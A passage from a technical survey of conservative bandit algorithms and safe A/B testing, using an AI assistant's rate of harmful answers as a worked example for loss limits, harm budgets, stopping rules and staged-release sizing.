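Wu and colleagues ran two sets of simulations, with about 4,000 repetitions for each point. The first set fixed the test at 10,000 exposures and varied α from 0 to 1. The regret of Conservative UCB rose relative to that of ordinary UCB as α approached zero. The second set fixed α at 0.1 and varied the length of the test. Conservative UCB did almost as well as ordinary UCB in long tests. One of Lattimore's methods, which meets the limit only at the end of the test, had low regret because it can explore early, but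 it broke the limit in the early exposures. All the alternatives differed from the baseline by 0.1, so the simulations provide little evidence about near ties.

### Small losses without end

A variant within the allowed fraction of the baseline never depletes the budget. If its mean benefit is 0.46, each use still adds 0.01 to the budget. Over a million uses, the budget would keep growing even though the variant would produce 40,000 fewer successes than the baseline.

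An operator who follows Conservative UCB will eventually stop using this variant, because the rule is designed to find the most useful one. This learning, rather than the limit, ends the loss. The limit also permits the operator to stop the test early and release the variant to everyone.

The differences that cause the most loss during a test are usually much smaller than the limit allows. With success rates near 50% and a million exposures split evenly, the conventional test needs all million to detect a difference of about 0.003, while the limit allows a difference of 0.05. The limit therefore protects users from clearly bad variants, which the operator would have identified fairly soon anyway, but does almost nothing to reduce losses when variants are nearly equal.

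The limit doesn't prevent losses from accumulating over successive releases. If the company makes each accepted variant the new baseline, the limit falls with it, and ten releases that each lose the permitted 10% leave 35% of the original benefit.

### Restating the limit in incidents

Limiting the loss to a percentage of successes is the wrong way to control a rare harm. The company's baseline gives a harmless answer in 99% of uses. If the company counts harmless answers as successes and allows a 10% loss, it requires only 89.1% of answers to be harmless, so up to 10.9% can be harmful, nearly eleven times the current rate of 1%.

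The company can fix this by setting the limit on harmful answers directly. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, use a limit of this form, in which the total expected cost may be at most 1 + α times the baseline's. If each harmful answer costs 1 and the baseline's risk is p, the budget after t requests is

(1 + α) · p · t − expected harmful answers so far.

With α at 5%, the highest average rate is 1.05%, the same as the company's threshold. The table compares this limit with others. The last two columns show how one use of each candidate changes the budget, measured in harmful answers.

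| Limit | Harmful answers allowed in 100,000 | One use of the 1.1% candidate | One use of the 2% candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer harmless answers | 10,900 | adds 0.098 | adds 0.089 |
| 10% more harmful answers | 1,100 | no change | spends 0.009 |
| 5% more harmful answers | 1,050 | spends 0.0005 | spends 0.0095 |
| 50 extra harmful answers in total | 1,050 | spends 0.001 | spends 0.01 |

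The second limit lets the company give everyone the 1.1% candidate forever. A percentage limit on incidents is much tighter than one on successes, but it still allows a small loss to continue indefinitely.

The limit in the last row is a harm budget, the total excess harm that the company sets as a limit before the test. Every use of a variant riskier than the baseline uses up some of it, however small the difference. The 1.1% candidate uses up the budget of 50 extra harmful answers in 50,000 requests, and the 2% candidate does so in 5,000. A company can also use such a budget to decide what percentage of users should get a new release.

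A harm budget may run out before the company knows whether a candidate is worse. By the conventional formula, testing long enough to find that the 1.1% candidate is worse causes about 85 extra harmful answers, even if the company already knows the baseline's rate. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about their own limit. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the total allowance stays the same however long the test runs. They call the problem "trivially hard" in this case, meaning that no method can do well.

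The company also has to allow for uncertainty about the candidate's harm rate. If the candidate has given 110 harmful answers in 10,000 uses, the best estimate is 10 more than the baseline would have given. A cautious company would deduct 30 from its budget, because the standard confidence interval for the candidate's rate extends to about 1.3%, or 130 harmful answers in 10,000 uses. Under the 5% limit, each of the first trials requires about 2,000 baseline requests, for the same reason as when the company chooses versions at random.

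### Less cautious accounting

Later methods reduce the extra regret caused by the loss limit mainly by estimating the budget more accurately. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) compared Conservative UCB with a hypothetical version that knows the budget exactly. The hypothetical version had almost the same regret as a method with no limit, so most of Conservative UCB's extra regret came from valuing past uses at loose lower bounds, and very little came from the limit itself.

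To fix this, they add up the benefit users actually received and subtract one allowance for chance, instead of a separate allowance for each variant. They also let the operator use the most promising variant that fits the budget, where Conservative UCB would go straight to the baseline. They evaluated both changes in tests of a million exposures, with ten variants and an α of 5%. In the simulated problem where the new method had the smallest advantage, changing the accounting alone cut regret by 43%, widening the choice of variants alone cut it by 12%, and making both changes cut it by 51%.

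Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, go further by applying the limit to the benefit actually received, which they call a "sample-path" constraint. The operator tries a variant only if the total benefit would stay above the limit even if the trial yielded nothing. With the figures used earlier, the operator still needs nine uses of the baseline before the first trial. But if that trial yields a benefit of 1, it adds 0.55 to the budget, enough for another trial. Under Conservative UCB, the operator would keep counting that benefit as zero until the variant had been tried many times.

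This limit holds with certainty, and the extra loss from enforcing it doesn't grow with T. Certainty is possible because Du and colleagues assume that the baseline always yields the same known benefit, or at least a benefit above some known positive minimum. A bank deposit, one of their examples, fits this assumption, but an AI assistant doesn't. The company's baseline gives an average of 100 harmful answers in 10,000 requests, but the count exceeds 105 by chance in about three tests out of ten. No method can guarantee that actual harm stays at most 5% above the expected figure if the baseline itself often exceeds that limit.

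### Checking the limit less often

A company may review results every few days instead of after every request, so Garcelon and colleagues study a limit that applies only at fixed checkpoints. Between checkpoints, the operator may try an alternative if using only the baseline afterward would bring the total back above the limit by the next checkpoint.

If there is a checkpoint every 1,000 exposures, with μ₀ at 0.5 and α at 0.1 as before, the operator can begin with 100 uses of an untried variant. Even if all 100 yield nothing, the remaining 900 uses of the baseline yield the required total of 450. Under constant checking, the operator could also make 100 trials in 1,000 exposures by using the baseline nine times before each trial. Checkpoints let the operator collect the data at the start, but just as many users might get a worthless variant in that period.

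If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the limit adds nothing to the regret bound. In Garcelon and colleagues' simulations, based on real users' ratings of jokes, regret likewise approached that of a method with no limit as the checkpoints became sparser. If someone else can choose the checkpoints without warning, the operator has to stay within the limit at every exposure.

### Different users, different baselines

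The current system may treat users differently, so its expected benefit can change from one exposure to the next. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) handles this by assuming the benefit is a weighted sum of known features of the user and the option. The operator estimates the weights and tries the most promising option only if the budget stays positive under every plausible set of weights.

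Their bound on the number of times the operator has to fall back on the baseline doesn't grow with T, whereas Wu and colleagues' bound grows with the logarithm of T. Du and colleagues object that the new bound also grows with the logarithm of T if the operator follows the usual practice of setting the error probability to 1/T. The bound is also very large, at about 130 million uses of the baseline with four features, an error probability of 0.1%, the paper's scale constants set to 1 and the same benefits as before.

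Kazerouni and colleagues' simulations were much more favourable. With 100 options and four features, their method's initial cautious phase ended well within 40,000 exposures. Their method never broke the loss limit in the first 1,000 exposures, while an ordinary method broke it in a significant share of them.

A weighted sum is often too simple, so Deb and colleagues let the operator use any model that learns to predict losses, such as a neural network. The operator usually chooses the option with the lowest predicted loss. The higher another option's predicted loss, the less often the operator tries it. Before each trial, the operator adds an allowance for prediction error to the predicted losses so far and checks the total against the limit.

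That allowance is a serious obstacle when harms are rare. After 10,000 exploratory uses, with a 5% chance of error, it is at least 3,700 harmful answers. If the baseline's rate of harmful answers is 1% and the company permits 10% more, or 1.1%, the budget grows by only one harmful answer per 1,000 requests, so the company would need about 3.7 million requests to cover the allowance.

Deb and colleagues' other method suits rare harms better in one respect, because the learning part of its regret grows with the square root of the best policy's total loss instead of the square root of T. If the best policy causes harm in 1% of a million requests, those square roots are 100 and 1,000. The limit adds a separate term to the regret, which still grows as α shrinks.

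### A control group and changing conditions

All these limits compare the test with what the baseline would have done, which is hard to know if conditions change. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit relative to a control group's policy. Its main example is farms trying new treatments season after season. The limit applies to every decision separately, as in the last section. Each user's expected benefit must be at least a fraction 1 − ε of what the control policy would give, so good results for one farm don't make up for a loss on another.

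The operator doesn't know the control policy's benefit in advance. To be cautious, the operator sets the limit using the highest plausible value, gives older data less weight, and less often chooses options that seem to fall below the limit. Some violations still occur, and their expected number is on the order of the number of unknown weights in the model, ignoring logarithmic factors. A treatment whose benefit is within a fraction ε of the control policy's doesn't count as a violation, so here too the limit permits a small loss indefinitely.

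In simulations with 10 users, five options and 1,000 seasons, the new method's violations of the loss limit fell to zero after an initial period, whether conditions changed gradually or periodically. The four comparison methods kept breaking the limit. But they are not designed to respect one, so the result doesn't show how the new method compares with other conservative methods.

The method also requires each option's average benefit to stay the same, although how much results vary may change from season to season. Das and colleagues name this requirement as their main limitation, but argue that it is reasonable if the operator measures the difference between a treatment and a control at the same site. For example, if harder questions raise the risk of the company's baseline and its candidate equally, the difference doesn't change. If the new questions raise only the candidate's risk, the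 difference changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

Wu and colleagues give a version for alternatives whose benefits can change in any way, provided the baseline's benefit stays fixed. The bound on the benefit lost because of the limit grows as 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀). In their simulated case, that factor rises from 20 to 400. They leave open whether a better method could avoid the increase.

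## When should a comparison stop?

A comparison should stop when further testing would cause more harm than it prevents after release. The operator can calculate that point in advance if they know how much the two variants differ in safety. Otherwise, they can decide when to stop by checking the results as they come in, but they need statistics that stay valid under repeated checks. If the variants are almost identical, the test may never end unless the operator also decides how small a difference to ignore.

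### Harm during and after the test

Suppose an operator gives each of two variants to n users, then releases the one with the lower observed rate of harm to everyone else. The horizon T now includes the people who use the system after the test, so T − 2n of them get the released variant. The test adds n·g in harm, where g is the risk difference. If the operator picks the wrong variant, each later user bears an extra risk of g. The expected total is

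n·g + (T − 2n)·g·P(wrong choice).

The operator picks the wrong variant if chance shifts the difference between the observed frequencies by more than g in its favour. That difference has a standard error of √(v/n), where v is the sum of the two variances p(1 − p). The chance of a wrong choice is therefore the area under a standard bell curve beyond g·√(n/v). For the company's 1% baseline and 1.1% candidate, v is about 0.0208. With ten million users in all, the results are:

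| Users per variant | Extra harmful answers in the test | Chance of wrong choice | Expected extra harmful answers afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 24% | 2,430 | 2,440 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 6% | 598 | 648 |
| 148,000 | 148 | 0.4% | 37 | 185 |
| 163,000 | 163 | 0.25% | 25 | 188 |
| 400,000 | 400 | under 0.001% | under 1 | 400 |

The shortest test adds only ten harmful answers while it runs, but it has about a one-in-four chance of giving nearly ten million people the worse variant. The total number of harmful answers is lowest at about 148,000 users per variant. Shortening that test by 98,000 users per variant adds about 460 harmful answers, while lengthening it by the same amount adds about 64, so an operator who is unsure of the right length should err on the long side.

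The conventional sample-size formula gave 163,000, which is close to the best length here only by coincidence, because the formula does not depend on T, the total number of users. The best length is about 67,000 per variant when T is one million and about 324,000 when T is one billion.

### Explore, then commit

Bandit theory calls this plan "explore-then-commit". Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, derive its best length for outcomes with bell-curve noise of variance 1. They replace T − 2n with T, which slightly overstates the harm after the test, and find the n that minimizes the total:

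n = (2/g²) · W( T²g⁴ / 32π ).

W(y) is the number w for which w·eʷ = y, and for large y it grows roughly as the logarithm of y. For outcomes with a different spread, the operator first divides g by the standard deviation of a single outcome. That standard deviation is about 0.102 for the assistant, so the formula gives 149,000 users per variant. The paper's bound on the total is about 192 extra harmful answers, compared with 185 from the direct calculation.

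If the company knows g, it can do much better by watching the results as they arrive. Garivier and colleagues use the sequential probability ratio test to decide when to stop. Under their rule, the company in the example stops as soon as one variant has produced about 71 more harmful answers than the other from the same number of users. This takes about 71,000 users per variant on average, and the chance of a wrong choice is about one in a thousand. The expected total falls from 185 to around 80.

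Garivier and colleagues also work out the least possible regret for each kind of plan when T is very large. The table lists these values as multiples of (log T)/g, for outcomes with variance 1.

| | Length fixed in advance | Results decide when to commit | Operator never commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| g known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| g unknown | no suitable length | 4 | 2 |

Committing doubles the regret because the operator can't switch back if the variant that looked better turns out to be worse. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) points out that this doubling depends on the operator alternating evenly between the variants before committing. If the operator could use any rule before committing, an operator who never committed would also fit the definition, and the factor of two would disappear.

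### Stopping rules for an unknown difference

If the company doesn't know g, it can easily choose a test that is far too long or too short. A test with 148,000 users per variant is the right length for the 1.1% candidate. For a 2% candidate, the same test adds about 1,480 harmful answers, while a test with 4,400 users per variant would have kept the total to about 50. For a 1.03% candidate, it leaves a 21% chance of a wrong choice, and the expected total is about 650 added harmful answers.

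Garivier and colleagues solve this with a stopping rule that doesn't contain g. With variance 1, the operator stops after n users per variant once the observed averages differ by more than

√( 4·log(T/2n) / n ).

As with successive elimination, the test ends sooner when the difference is larger. If the company scales the rule to the assistant's noise, with ten million users in all, the test will typically stop after about 4,200 users per variant for the 2% candidate, 147,000 for the 1.1% candidate and 2.6 million for the 1.01% candidate. The proved guarantee is much weaker than these figures, and for the 1.1% candidate it allows more than 10,000 extra harmful answers, which is as bad as releasing the candidate untested.

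Past experience offers another way to choose a length. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, study marketing tests in which a firm tries two versions of an email or web page on some customers and sends the better one to the rest. They describe what the firm expects before the test with a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, shows how much the averages of similar versions have varied. If s is the standard deviation of one customer's response, the best number of users per variant is

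n = √( T(s/σ)²/4 + (¾(s/σ)²)² ) − ¾(s/σ)².

For large T, this is close to s√T/(2σ). Suppose the risks of the company's past versions averaged 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The formula gives about 150,000 users per variant. The expected total is around 340 extra harmful answers, roughly half of them during the test. The company picks the wrong variant about 8% of the time, but most of these mistakes do relatively little harm because the variants then differ by only about 0.02 points on average, compared with 0.11 points across all tests.

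A conventional test to detect a difference of 0.05 points would need 622,000 users per variant. If the company then released whichever variant looked safer, the expected total would be about 740. Feit and Berman argue that significance tests are designed to avoid declaring a difference where none exists, a mistake that costs a firm nothing because either version would do equally well. Significance testing also provides no rule for choosing which version to release when the result isn't significant.

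These averages hold only if the new versions resemble the old ones. A candidate trained with a new method, for instance, could have a risk far outside the range of past versions, so the company would need a rule that stops the comparison early when harm is high.

### Learning cheaply and choosing well

The formula for total harm combines two measures that bandit theory usually studies separately. "Cumulative regret" is the loss during the test, which here is n·g. "Simple regret" is the expected shortfall of the variant the operator finally chooses, which is g·P(wrong choice). Total harm is the cumulative regret plus the simple regret multiplied by the number of users after the test.

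*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) gives examples in which only the loss during testing or only the final choice matters. In a trial for a severe disease, the loss during the trial counts because every patient needs a good treatment. A cosmetics firm comparing face creams cares about the product it eventually sells and very little about the volunteers' skin during the test.

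Their main result is that the two aims conflict. A method that keeps cumulative regret low has to stop using the poor variants early, so it learns little about them. In the proof, the best and worst of three or more variants both happen to fail every time the operator tries them. The operator then can't tell which of them is the best. The probability of such bad luck falls exponentially with the number of trials, but a method that avoids poor performers makes few trials of either variant. In the short form that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give, the simple regret is always at least

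e^(−C·R),

where R is the cumulative regret and C is a positive constant that depends on the variants.

If R grows only as log n, as it does for the best methods, the simple regret can't fall faster than some power of n, whereas with an even split it falls exponentially. Bubeck and colleagues stress that this result applies to long tests. In tests of moderate length, a method designed for low cumulative regret can make a better final choice than an even split, because it concentrates on the variants that are hard to tell apart.

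The conflict is milder than it sounds for total harm. To keep the harm after release to about one incident among T users, the simple regret must be about 1/T, which by the formula above requires a cumulative regret of at least (log T)/C. An operator who accepts harm on the order of log T during the test can therefore hope for a reliable choice as well. This harm is largest when the variants are nearly equal, because C is then small.

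Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, combine the two measures in one model, with one loss for each user during the test and another for each user afterwards. They recommend a version of Thompson sampling in which the operator draws two different variants, a "leader" that is probably the best and a "challenger" that might be better, and flips a weighted coin to decide which one the next user gets. In their simulation with six variants and 100 million users, the test was much shorter when the challenger got more users than it would under ordinary Thompson sampling, with almost no effect on total regret.

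Qin and Russo's theory assumes that the benefit of choosing well is much greater than the cost of the test. They warn that it doesn't apply if few people will use the system or the differences are nearly undetectable. In those cases, they say, releasing a slightly inferior variant quickly may be better than running an expensive test.

### Checking the results repeatedly

The usual 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at the data, at a time fixed in advance. If the company looks more often and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, each look is another chance for a false alarm. With two identical variants, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten evenly spaced looks, and it approaches 100% if the company keeps looking indefinitely.

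A confidence sequence fixes this. It is a series of intervals, one for each n, and with probability at least 1 − δ they all contain the true value. The operator can check the interval after every outcome and stop at any time, for any reason, without invalidating the guarantee.

The simplest way to construct one is to divide the permitted error δ among all possible values of n. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, use intervals that extend

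√( (2/n) · ln(4n⁴/δ) )

on either side of the average, for outcomes with variance of at most 1. The interval at n misses the true value with probability at most δ/(2n⁴), and these probabilities add up to less than δ however long the test lasts. The intervals have to be much wider in return. With 100,000 outcomes and δ at 5%, this interval is 3.7 times as wide as one from the same inequality for a single look.

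The likelihood ratio gives a more efficient confidence sequence. If the candidate's true risk is q, the chance that the evidence will ever favour a given other rate p by 1,000 to 1 is at most one in 1,000, no matter how often the company looks. This is because the expected value of the ratio stays at 1. The same holds for an average of the ratios for many values of p. After each answer, the company can therefore exclude every q against which this average has ever reached 20 to 1, and the true risk will remain in the sequence with probability at least 95%.

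A company that needs to check the results only a few times can use a simpler method. If it plans ten checks and allows a 0.5% chance of error at each, its intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as ordinary ones. After 110 harmful answers in 10,000, the interval for the harmful-answer rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.4%, instead of from 0.9% to 1.3%. The maximum length of the test rises by about 70%, but the test will often end sooner.

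Even with a valid stopping rule, the winner's observed result tends to be too favourable, because the operator is more likely to stop when chance has helped it. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (Zhang, Fiez and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes testing in two phases. The operator first tests many candidates, dropping the weaker ones in rounds. The operator then compares the survivor with the current version in an ordinary evenly split test, and releases it only if it does better on every measure, such as revenue and safety. The second phase exposes more users to a candidate that may be worse, but it tests only one candidate.

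### Finding the best safe variant

As with the doubly optimistic rule, an operator looking for the best safe variant can reject a candidate on either safety or benefit, whichever takes less evidence. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies how to divide exposures between measuring safety and measuring benefit when unsafe variants are allowed during the test. In each round of its method, the operator measures the risks to within some margin of error, then measures the benefits, and then halves the margin for the next round.

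The operator can reject a variant as less helpful only after finding a more helpful one that has been shown to be safe. Showing that the earlier 1.04% candidate is more helpful than the baseline takes about 1,400 exposures per variant, but showing that it is safe takes 8.1 million. Until then, the operator can't reject other variants for being less helpful than this candidate.

Most of this work assumes that every exposure reveals both benefit and harm. Cai and Kandasamy consider the case in which the operator can test them separately, as drug developers do when they measure a compound's potency, solubility and toxicity in different experiments. They show that checking safety first wastes tests on useless variants that are close to the safety limit, while looking for the most useful variant first wastes tests on comparing variants that are plainly unsafe.

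In Cai and Kandasamy's method, the operator tests the most promising variants for both benefit and safety and drops each one as soon as either result is clear enough. One broken safety limit is enough to reject a variant, but the final choice has to pass every limit and beat the other safe variants. Cai and Kandasamy prove that no method needs substantially fewer tests when the permitted chance of error is very small. They count all tests equally, though, and testing safety separately reduces harm to users only if the operator can run the safety tests without involving users.

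An operator can reduce exposures further by looking for any acceptable variant instead of the best one. *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2026) studies how to find one variant whose average exceeds a known threshold, or report that none does. The operator can stop after confirming one variant that is comfortably above the threshold, but needs evidence against every variant to report that none exceeds it. When the permitted error is very small, ruling out ten variants that all miss the threshold by the same amount takes about ten times as many exposures as confirming one that exceeds it by that amount.

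### A tolerance for near ties

Li and Cheung leave out the case in which the best variant is exactly at the threshold, because no finite test can settle it. Variants very close to the threshold are also hard to judge. Two variants with risks of 1.0499% and 1.0501% are on opposite sides of the company's threshold, but the company will probably reach the same conclusion about both and be wrong about one.

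*Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2024) gives an example with three variants that the operator can mix. At first, the best plan within the limits uses only the first variant. Changing one limit's coefficients by 0.005 makes a different mixture the best, and the number of samples needed to identify it rises to around 40,000, or 1/0.005². In *Safely Optimal* (ICML 2026), Das, Azize and Basu show that identifying the exact safe optimum is statistically unstable in this way. They instead look for a safe choice whose benefit is within a tolerance ε of the best.

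With a tolerance ε, the operator can stop as soon as the data show that the current favourite is at most ε worse than any alternative. Suppose the operator accepts a difference in risk of 0.05 percentage points between two equally useful variants. If both have a risk of 1% and show equal rates in the test, a single planned look at about 304,000 users per variant is enough for a 95% interval to exclude larger differences. Halving ε would quadruple that number, but for any given ε the test has a maximum length. Allowing the test to stop early makes that maximum somewhat larger, but the test ends much sooner if one variant is clearly worse.

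The tolerance also limits the harm from near ties. If the true difference is at most 0.05 points, the test with 304,000 users per variant adds at most about 152 harmful answers. With ten million users in all, a wrong choice could add as many as 4,700 more after release. The expected number after release is at most about 410, because the company is less likely to choose the worse variant when the difference is larger.

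A tolerance on safety lets the operator choose a variant that exceeds the limit, whereas a tolerance on benefit only makes the choice slightly less useful to users. Camilleri and colleagues allow both, so the variant they choose may exceed the threshold by up to ε. *Safely Optimal* and the earlier paper by Das and Basu apply the tolerance only to benefit. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) observes that methods which find good options quickly can guarantee safety only to within a given precision. An operator who must not exceed 1.05% can allow for this by testing against a stricter limit of 1.00% with a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points. The operator will then reject some safe variants with risks between 1.00% and 1.05%.

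### Showing that a candidate is no worse

A test may find "no significant difference" between two variants only because it was too small, so this result doesn't show that they are equally safe. With 10,000 users per variant, a conventional test of the 1.1% candidate finds no significant difference almost nine times out of ten. If the baseline gives 100 harmful answers and the candidate 110, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.18 to +0.38 percentage points. The candidate could be slightly safer than the baseline or more than a third riskier. Treating this result as evidence of safety gives an operator a reason to run small tests, because they are less likely to detect a difference.

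A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The operator chooses ε in advance, assumes that the candidate's risk exceeds the baseline's by at least ε, and releases the candidate only if the data rule this out, which requires the upper end of the interval for the difference to be below ε. In the small test, the upper end is 0.38 points, so the candidate fails for any ε up to that size. In a large enough test, a candidate can be significantly worse than the baseline and still pass, as long as the whole interval is below ε.

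One way to choose ε is to decide how many extra incidents would be acceptable after release and divide by the number of users. The acceptable number of incidents should be small if the harm is severe. The table shows how many users the company needs for a candidate whose true risk equals the baseline's 1% to have an 80% chance of passing, while a candidate that is worse by ε has at most a 2.5% chance.

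| Extra harmful answers accepted in 10 million uses | ε, in percentage points | Users needed per variant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 155,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 622,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 3.9 million |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 15.5 million |

The test in the second row needs about twice as many users as the test in the last section of the argument about near ties, because there the company could release either variant, and here it has to show that a particular one is within the tolerance. If the candidate is safer, with a risk of 0.9%, about 66,000 users per variant are enough at an ε of 0.05 percentage points. If its risk is 1.04%, it is within the tolerance, but so close to the limit that the company would need about 16 million users per variant to show it. In that case, the company should end the test at its planned length and keep the baseline.

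The last row of the table is impossible with ten million users. For a rare harm with baseline risk p, the sample size is about 15.7·p/ε² per variant, and it can't exceed T/2. The smallest number of extra incidents that a test can be designed to rule out, ε·T, is therefore about

5.6 · √(p·T),

where p·T is the number of incidents the baseline would cause among all T users. For the 1% harm, that is about 1,770 extra incidents on top of 100,000, an increase of less than 2%. For a severe harm that affects one user in 100,000, it is 56 extra incidents on top of 100, even if the company puts every user in the test. To rule out a smaller increase in severe harm, the company needs evidence from outside the live comparison.

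## How large should each stage of a release be?

Operators usually give a new version to a few users first and to more users as results come in. Engineers call this a phased release and often call the first stage a canary. A stage is small enough if it would stay within its harm budget even if the new version were as risky as the evidence so far allows. A fixed share of traffic, such as 5%, doesn't ensure this, because the harm depends on the number of exposures.

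### A rule for stage size

In this section the reference is the baseline, so excess risk means how far the candidate's risk lies above the baseline's. Let u be the highest excess risk that is still plausible before a stage begins. A stage with m exposures then adds at most m·u to the expected harm. If the operator accepts at most b extra incidents in that stage, the rule is

m ≤ b / u.

Suppose the company accepts up to 50 extra harmful answers per stage, and is convinced from tests before release that the candidate's risk is at most 5 percentage points above the baseline's 1%. The first stage can then have 50/0.05 = 1,000 exposures. Without those tests, the first stage could have only about 50 exposures, because the candidate might give a harmful answer nearly every time.

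During each stage, the company gives the baseline to an equal number of other users, so that a change in the questions affects both groups. If both groups show a 1% rate after the first stage, the observed difference is zero, with a standard error of 0.445 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.645 standard errors above zero, or 0.73 points, so the second stage can have about 6,800 exposures. If the second stage also shows no difference, the combined data lower the limit to 0.26 points, and the third stage can have about 19,000 exposures.

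The table continues the calculation and compares it with a test of the 1.1% candidate in which the observed rates happen to equal the true ones.

| Stage | Highest plausible excess risk, no difference seen | Exposures | Highest plausible excess risk, 1.1% candidate | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 1,000 | 5 points | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 6,800 | 0.85 | 5,900 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 19,000 | 0.39 | 13,000 |
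| 4 | 0.14 | 35,000 | 0.27 | 19,000 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 54,000 | 0.22 | 23,000 |

The 1.1% candidate reaches 163,000 exposures, the size of the conventional test, during its ninth stage. By the end of that stage it has added about 174 harmful answers, although no single stage added more than 31. A budget for each stage doesn't limit the total, so nine stages could add as many as 450 harmful answers without breaking the rule.

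These limits are rough. Each has about a 5% chance of being too low, and these chances add up. To keep the total to 5% over five limits, the company can allow 1% for each, which reduces the second and third stages to about 4,800 and 11,700 exposures. If it wants to enlarge or stop a stage at any moment, it needs a confidence sequence.

The formula also fails if no incidents have occurred, because the estimated standard error is then zero. The 95% upper limit on the risk after n exposures is then about 3/n, so the next stage can have b·n/3 exposures. That is 17 times as many as in all earlier stages together if the budget is 50 incidents, but only a third as many if it is one severe incident. With the smaller budget and the same starting ceiling of 5 points, the company would begin with 20 exposures and need 38 more stages to reach a million, even if no incidents occurred. For severe harms,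 lowering the ceiling through tests before release saves far more time than any refinement of the stages.

Common advice is to set the size of a stage as a share of traffic instead. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which covers changes to the instructions given to language models, recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back at once if results get worse. For a service with 100,000 requests a day, that means 5,000 to 20,000 exposures. With an excess risk of 5 percentage points, these would add 250 to 1,000 harmful answers if nobody rolled back early. For a service with ten million requests a day, following the same advice could add 25,000 to 100,000.

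### One budget for the whole release

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) replaces the separate budgets with a single one. It defines the added harm of a release as the sum, over all users who received the candidate, of each user's harm with the candidate minus the harm the same user would have had with the baseline. (The paper counts benefits, so its losses and its budget are negative. The signs here are reversed.) Before the release, the operator chooses a budget B and a tolerance δ, and the method must keep the probability that the added harm reaches B to at most δ. The aim is to reach an even split between the versions as fast as this condition permits.

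The method first divides δ among the stages. If stage j has at most a δⱼ chance of exhausting the budget, given that earlier stages did not, then the chance of getting through every stage is at least

(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)…(1 − δ_J),

where J is the number of stages. The operator needs this product to be at least 1 − δ. With a δ of 5% and five equal stages, each δⱼ is about 1.02%. The operator can also hold back part of the budget for later stages, or settle a stage's tolerance just before it starts.

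Next comes the Bayesian update. For each variant, the operator describes its average harm before the release with a bell curve, the prior, which has mean a and variance s². Suppose n users then have an average harm of x, and the variance of a single outcome is v. The updated curve has

variance = 1 / (1/s² + n/v), and mean = variance × (a/s² + n·x/v).

The new mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of the data, in which the prior has the same weight as data from v/s² users. If the company's prior for the candidate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, that weight equals about 25 answers, so the data soon outweigh the prior.

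Now suppose that M users have already received the candidate and suffered H incidents, and that the next stage would add m users. Write ν₁ and ν₀ for the current estimates of the candidate's and the baseline's risk, s₁² and s₀² for the variances of those estimates, and v₁ and v₀ for the variances of single outcomes. The total cost at the end of the next stage then has

mean = H + m·ν₁ − (M + m)·ν₀,

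variance = m²·s₁² + m·v₁ + (M + m)²·s₀² + (M + m)·v₀.

The terms with squares come from errors in the estimated averages, which push every user's expected cost in the same direction. The other terms come from chance differences between users. The stage is acceptable if

B − mean ≥ q·√variance,

where q is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of δⱼ in the tail, or 2.32 for a δⱼ of 1.02%. Squaring both sides, with equality, gives a quadratic equation in m. The operator uses the largest whole-number solution that also satisfies the original condition, up to half of the stage's users. If even half would be acceptable, the operator assigns half. If no size is acceptable, nobody gets the candidate in that stage.

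For the company's first stage, suppose that it knows the baseline's 1% exactly and that its prior for the candidate is also centred on 1%. The equation reduces to

q²·s₁²·m² + q²·(v₁ + v₀)·m − B² = 0.

With a budget of 50 for the whole release and a prior standard deviation of 2 points, m is about 1,050. If the candidate's observed rate stays at 1%, the next four stages have about 6,000, 11,000, 11,000 and 7,800 exposures. The stages shrink at the end because the company never learns which of the candidate's users would have had a harmful answer anyway. So uncertainty about how much harm the candidate has added so far keeps growing and takes up more of the budget.

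The simple rule also stalls if its budget of 50 extra incidents has to cover the whole release. If the data show no difference between the versions, total exposures to the candidate approach a limit of about 47,000, because at that point the data are still consistent with 50 extra incidents. Doubling the budget quadruples this limit, which is another form of the square-root law for worst-case harm.

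### How well the method kept to its budget

Li and colleagues simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users, in which individual outcomes had a variance of 10. With very vague priors, a budget of 500 and a tolerance of 5%, their formula assigns only 13 of the first 500 users to the candidate. Larger budgets and tolerances generally led to faster releases. In one scenario, the candidate began 2 units worse than the baseline and improved by half a unit per stage until it was 2 units better. A small budget with a low tolerance could keep that release from ever reaching an even split. Holding back budget in the early stages made the release faster overall, because some budget was left when the candidate became better than the baseline.

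Li and colleagues checked the guarantee with 5,000 simulations for each of five kinds of outcome, using a budget of 500 and a tolerance of 5%.

| Outcomes | Runs that exhausted the budget |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1.22% |
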